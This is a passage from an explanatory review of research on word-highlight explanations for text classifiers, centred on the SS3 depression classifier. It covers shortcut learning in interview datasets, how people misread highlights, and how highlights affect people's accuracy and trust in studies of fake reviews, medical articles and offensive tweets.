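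Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on only one side of the conversation. One model was a Longformer, a transformer for long texts. The other was a graph network that gives every word a probability of indicating depression. They tested both on 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people:

| Model | F1, participant's words only | F1, Ellie's words only |
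|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both models did better without any of the participants' words. To find out why, the researchers marked where the graph network's depression words occurred in each interview. These words were spread throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's speech they were concentrated in a short passage after the midpoint, which included questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop".

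Ellie, the interviewer, asked these questions mainly when someone had said yes to an earlier one about a diagnosis, so the model had learned to recognise her reaction to the answer. It did not use the question "have you been diagnosed with depression", presumably because Ellie also asked it of people who then said no. The researchers also trained the Longformer on only half of each interview. Ellie's side of the second half alone gave an F1 of 0.84, the same as the full interview, and her side of the first half gave 0.60.

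In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two more datasets. On Italian interviews with 116 people, the Longformer had an F1 of 0.98 using the interviewer's words and 0.79 using the participants'. The graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week.

The graph network's F1 was much lower on DAIC-WOZ interviews that had not been used to choose the best configurations. It fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with Ellie's words and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participants'. The Longformer now did better with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). Both the shortcut and the graph network's advantage over the Longformer were therefore less dependable than they had first seemed.

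### Who can recognise a bad cue?

Accurately showing which words a classifier relied on can expose a bad cue, but only to a reader who can recognise that the cue is bad. A psychologist who saw "therapy" highlighted in a transcript would have little reason to object, because the word looks like good evidence of depression. The researchers became suspicious because they had separated the speakers. To understand what the model was doing, they also needed to know how Ellie chose her questions.

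For the self-harm task, Burdisso and colleagues had no labelled data to test their models on, so they printed the words with the highest values and checked whether the list "made sense to us", which it did. This check would catch a badly broken model, but not a misleading word that happens to fit the subject. The models that passed it had precisions from 0.20 to 0.71.

Even when a word looks like poor evidence, it can be hard to tell whether it misleads a model. The language models in Loweimi and colleagues' study often cited "erm" as a sign of anxiety. Half the speakers were over 62, and the researchers argue that hesitation in older people's speech does not indicate anxiety. Speech recognition software tends to leave such sounds out, so the researchers could compare results with and without many of them. For Phi-4, the model they discuss, the correlation between its estimates and the speakers'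 own anxiety scores rose from 0.47 to 0.50 with two versions of the software but fell to 0.43 with a third, so the experiment didn't settle whether "erm" was misleading the model.

Suspicious words in SS3 would be easier to judge if the display showed how many different people in each category had used them. This would reveal, for example, whether "Gank" came from one depressed user or twenty. A developer could also retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different user each time, and see which words' confidence values fall sharply. SS3 keeps only the total count of each word, so the developer has to record who used it before discarding the training posts.

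## Do people read word highlights correctly and decide better with them?

Burdisso and his co-authors designed SS3's colours for readers such as psychologists, who have to judge how much a word counted and whether to accept the classifier's label. Other researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly by comparing participants who saw highlighted words with participants who saw plain text. They measured whether highlights help people understand a classifier, make better decisions and trust the classifier more. Highlights often improve one of these outcomes but not the others.

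### Judging how much a coloured word counted

People read word highlights with a bias. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences from restaurant reviews, with stronger colour on the words that mattered more to a model. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model. The ratings should have depended only on the colour, but they also depended on the word's length, its capital letters, its grammatical role and how late in the experiment the sentence appeared. The researchers had expected length to matter because a longer word has a larger coloured area.

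*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced these effects with longer texts from Wikipedia, both with colours based on SHAP values and with random colours. With random colours, long words are no darker than short ones on average, so the effect of word length cannot come from long words being more important to the model. The study's main finding is that the words next to a coloured word also change how important it seems.

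SS3's display probably has the same problem. "Psychiatrist" has three times as many letters as "kill", so its highlight covers about three times the area when both have the same shade, and a psychologist may overrate the word. Printing the confidence value under each word would let readers check their impression.

Colouring whole sentences leads to other mistakes. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people whether medical articles belonged to the topics a classifier had assigned them. The classifier, a logistic regression on single words, coloured each sentence by how strongly it indicated the topic and displayed its confidence in the topic as a percentage. Twelve participants believed that a darker sentence contained more words about the topic, although one word that strongly indicates the topic can be enough to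 make a sentence dark.

Some participants also seem to have misread the percentages, taking a confidence near 50 per cent to mean "somewhat confident" even though a video had told them it meant the system was highly unsure. Two participants stopped using the colours when the confidence was low, even though the darkest sentence might still have been the most relevant part of the article. SS3's confidence values, which are not probabilities, are even harder to interpret.

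### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new text, or edit the text to change the output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested both abilities with 173 crowd workers, using classifiers that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the writer's opinion of the hotel.

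Participants practised on 20 reviews, where most groups saw highlighted words after each guess and could watch the highlights change as they edited. The 10 test reviews had no highlights, so the test measured what people had learned about the classifier. One classifier was a logistic regression model, which could show its own word coefficients, and the other was BERT:

| Classifier and highlights during practice | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence on test reviews |
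|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no highlights | 53.1% | 5.9 points |
| Logistic regression, its own coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT, coefficients of a linear model that imitates it | 60.5% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, the same coefficients and a list of 40 strong words | 55.7% | 23.6 points |

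None of the highlights made people significantly better at guessing the label. All groups stayed fairly close to the 50 per cent expected from chance, including the group that saw the exact coefficients of the logistic regression model. People can therefore see the true word weights of an inherently interpretable model and still be unable to predict what it will do.

One likely reason is that people cannot add up so many numbers in their heads. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property prices in which participants could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. An SS3 total for one user can be the sum of thousands of word values.

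Participants did somewhat better at editing reviews to lower the model's confidence. They lowered it by 21.3 points while the logistic regression coefficients were visible, compared with 8.0 without them. On the test reviews, which had no highlights, this advantage shrank to about 3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 6.0, so it could be due to chance. (The paper's text calls the difference significant at the 5 per cent level, but its table only at the 10 per cent level.) People could use the word weights while they saw them but remembered little about them. This may not matter much for SS3, because its users can keep the display open while they work.

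The most effective aid was the list of 40 words, the 20 strongest for each label. About one edit in five used a word from it. The words came from a second model that agreed with BERT on only about 88 per cent of reviews. Rudin warns against this kind of substitute, but people learned more about BERT from the list than from LIME or integrated gradients. PySS3 users can produce a similar list from SS3's own values, without a second model. Giving psychologists this list before they look at any individual history would be sensible, though Arora and colleagues did not test a list with their logistic regression model.

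In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested whether people can spot a bad classifier from its highlights. They trained two neural networks for each task, one properly and one deliberately worse. Participants saw two copies of the same text, each highlighting the words that mattered most to one of the networks, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. A confident right answer scored 1 and a confident wrong answer scored −1.

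For product reviews, the best of the nine explanation methods scored 0.07 on average, which was not significantly better than highlighting random words. For abstracts of scientific articles, the best score was 0.24, reached only when both networks had classified the abstract correctly. When the highlighted fragments were of similar quality, participants tended to prefer the network with more of them. A display may therefore look more convincing simply because more words are coloured.

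In another task, participants saw only three fragments from a text and had to guess its category. With fragments chosen by LIME, the average score was about 0.7 on both datasets, compared with less than 0.1 for random words. When the network had misclassified the text, participants scored points for guessing the network's wrong category, and the average with LIME was still 0.64. The fragments helped people work out what the network had predicted, but they made a wrong prediction look almost as reasonable as a right one.

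### Deciding better with highlights

Most users of SS3 don't need to imitate it. They want to make a better decision about the person who wrote the posts. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, measured this with the same kind of hotel reviews. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine on word counts, which labelled 87 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Each group of 80 crowd workers judged 20 reviews per person:

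| What participants saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and the ten strongest words, shaded by weight | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shaded words without the label helped only slightly. Some of that improvement may have come from a single clue, the word "my". It was highlighted many times in a fake review used as a training example, and a participant reported looking for this pattern.

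Adding shaded words to the label raised accuracy by more than 10 points, which looks like strong evidence that word weights help people decide. But the participants could have become more accurate just by following the classifier more often. They agreed with it on 78.7 per cent of the reviews. If they had done so regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would have been:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

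Their actual accuracy was 0.725. These figures imply that they followed about 79 per cent of the classifier's correct labels and about 74 per cent of its wrong ones, so the shading did little to help them recognise its mistakes.

Following the classifier worked well here because it was much better at the task than the participants were. The depression classifier would be a poor one to follow, since only 44 per cent of its flags in the 2017 task were correct. A psychologist who accepted three quarters of its wrong flags would do worse than one who ignored it and read the posts.

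These displays shaded every important word blue, so people couldn't tell which label a word supported. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) compared this with a display that used red for words associated with fake reviews and green for words associated with genuine ones. All participants first went through a short tutorial. Blue highlights did not improve their accuracy significantly over no highlights, but red and green highlights raised it from about 60 to about 70 per cent.

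This result supports colouring words by the difference between two categories, with one colour for each direction. However, the colours also reveal much of the classifier's prediction, since it probably considers a mostly red review fake. Showing the predicted label as well brought no further significant gain, as one would expect if people had already worked it out. Only 26 of the 320 participants who saw red and green highlights, with or without further help, beat the classifier on the reviews they judged.

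In another experiment, Lai and colleagues compared highlights from the linear classifier and BERT. BERT was more accurate, at 90.9 per cent against 86.3, but people made better decisions with the linear classifier's highlights. BERT's highlights came either from its attention weights, which don't show which class a word supports, or from LIME, which does. The linear classifier's highlights also helped more than LIME's, so the missing direction in attention weights can't fully explain the difference. This is the best evidence that simple word weights are more useful to people than post-hoc explanations of a neural network, though it comes from a single task.

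Participants still had trouble understanding why the words mattered. "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake review, probably because people who imagine a hotel stay name the city instead of describing particular places. All the hotels were in Chicago, so the word would mean something different in a review of a New York hotel, and a reader who doesn't know why a word has its weight cannot tell when to ignore it. In a smaller study with 16 students, all 12 who learned from highlighted examples were confused about why certain words indicated fake or genuine reviews, and they made up their own reasons.

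The results were less encouraging for the medical articles. Participants were right about 63 per cent of the articles with colours and confidence percentages, and about 60 per cent without them. The difference was not significant, but with 360 judgements in each condition, its margin of error was roughly ±7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. With the extra information, people took longer (120 seconds per article instead of 105), but they felt more confident (5.2 out of 7 instead of 3.7) and found the classifier's predictions much easier to understand.

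Qu and colleagues chose articles so that half the assigned topics were wrong. Participants accepted almost 59 per cent of the topics in both conditions, and said they had trouble finding evidence against a topic. The colours could not help with this, because a sentence that the classifier rated as more likely to be off the topic than on it stayed white, like a neutral sentence. The instructions even said that sentences without colour contained no evidence. SS3's depression display also has no colour for evidence against a classification.

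Colours also affected what people read. Some participants read only the highlighted sentences and missed important information elsewhere. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made the same mistake with highlighted comments that might be toxic. This is a particular risk with SS3 because its display encourages psychologists to open only the darkest of several hundred posts. They may never read a worrying post if SS3 gives it a low value.

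The third task in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study gives little reason to think that highlights help people when the classifier is unsure. Participants saw the predicted category, its probability and fragments for and against it, and then chose the category themselves. For product reviews, LIME's fragments scored 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, while random words scored 0.53 and −0.43. People apparently followed the predicted category whichever words they saw.

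### Trust in words and in behaviour

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether truthful highlights make people trust a classifier more than meaningless ones. The participants imagined that they managed a company's social media account and had to identify offensive tweets. They classified 15 tweets alone, then classified the same tweets again with a classifier's labels. Some saw four highlighted words per tweet that had really counted towards the label, some saw four random words, and some saw no highlights. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about trust, with these average scores out of 5:

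| Classifier | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 97% accurate | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Simplified logistic regression, 76% accurate | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Neural network trained on reversed labels, 3% accurate | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than highlights did, and highlights never increased trust. With the most accurate classifier, both truthful and random highlights lowered trust. With the logistic regression classifier, only random highlights did, and with the worst classifier, highlights made no real difference.

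Papenmeier (2019) describes this classifier in *Trust in automated decision making*, the thesis behind the study. She made it less accurate by replacing every positive coefficient with 1 and every negative one with −1, so a mildly suspicious word counted as much as an insult. The truthful highlights were four words drawn at random from those that counted towards the label. They were accurate, but they didn't show that all words had equal weight or which words counted against the label. People who saw them trusted this crude classifier as much as people who saw no highlights.

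People who saw truthful highlights reported less trust than people who saw none, but they more often changed a correct answer to match the classifier's mistake. The most accurate classifier made at most about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets. When it did, participants who had been right the first time sometimes switched to its wrong answer. This happened in 36 per cent of possible cases with truthful highlights, 17 per cent with random ones and 6 per cent with none. The pattern is worrying, although each group contained only about 32 people and Papenmeier and colleagues caution that this measure still needs validation.

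Lai and Tan also tried random shading, and people followed the classifier significantly more often with it than with the label alone. They followed 73.4 per cent of its labels with random shading and 78.7 per cent with shading based on the real weights, so almost any shading might have persuaded most of the people persuaded by the real shading.

Random highlights increased reliance in the hotel experiment but reduced reported trust in the two better tweet classifiers. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Hardly anyone knows which words indicate a fake hotel review, so random highlights look as plausible as any others. In an offensive tweet, everyone can see that something is wrong if "the" is highlighted and the insult is not. Depression is probably closer to the tweet case, since most people have firm ideas about which words suggest it. Psychologists should therefore notice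 highlights that make no sense, but they could be too easily convinced when the highlights match what they expect.

Random words are a weak test of this danger because they are usually neither faithful nor plausible. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would also accept highlights that look meaningful but don't reflect the classifier. An experiment would need to compare such highlights, for example "therapy", with faithful ones that look odd, for example "Gank", and see which people believe.

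### Who took part, and what they judged

Several of these studies used classifiers that score words directly, as SS3 does:

| Study | Word-scoring classifier | Neural network | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Linear support vector machine | None | 80 crowd workers per condition |
| Lai and colleagues | Linear support vector machine | BERT | 480 crowd workers in each of three experiments |
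| Arora and colleagues | Logistic regression | BERT | 173 crowd workers |
| Qu and colleagues | Logistic regression | None | 30 people with or studying for a graduate degree |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Simplified logistic regression | Two convolutional networks | 286 people recruited online |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | None | Convolutional networks | 488 crowd workers, students and graduates |

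None of these studies tested SS3 or recruited mental health professionals. Their texts were single reviews, tweets or abstracts, so the results are little evidence of how people handle a history of several hundred posts.

Experts may not react as crowd workers do. Qu and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Panigutti and others in which clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of an AI system. Explanations did not make the clinicians more confident in their own diagnoses, although they did make the readers of medical articles more confident. Qu and colleagues suggest that the seriousness of the decision may explain the difference. Technical expertise doesn't seem to reliably prevent people from trusting a system too readily, since they also cite a study in which data scientists did so.

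Researchers could usefully test SS3 by giving psychologists the histories of users it had flagged, about half of them wrongly. Some psychologists would see plain text, some would see the usual colours marking evidence for depression, and some would also see a second colour marking evidence against it. They would decide whether each person needed a closer examination, and the researchers would count how many correct flags and how many wrong flags they accepted. If the colours raised both counts equally, they would only be making psychologists more willing to agree with SS3.
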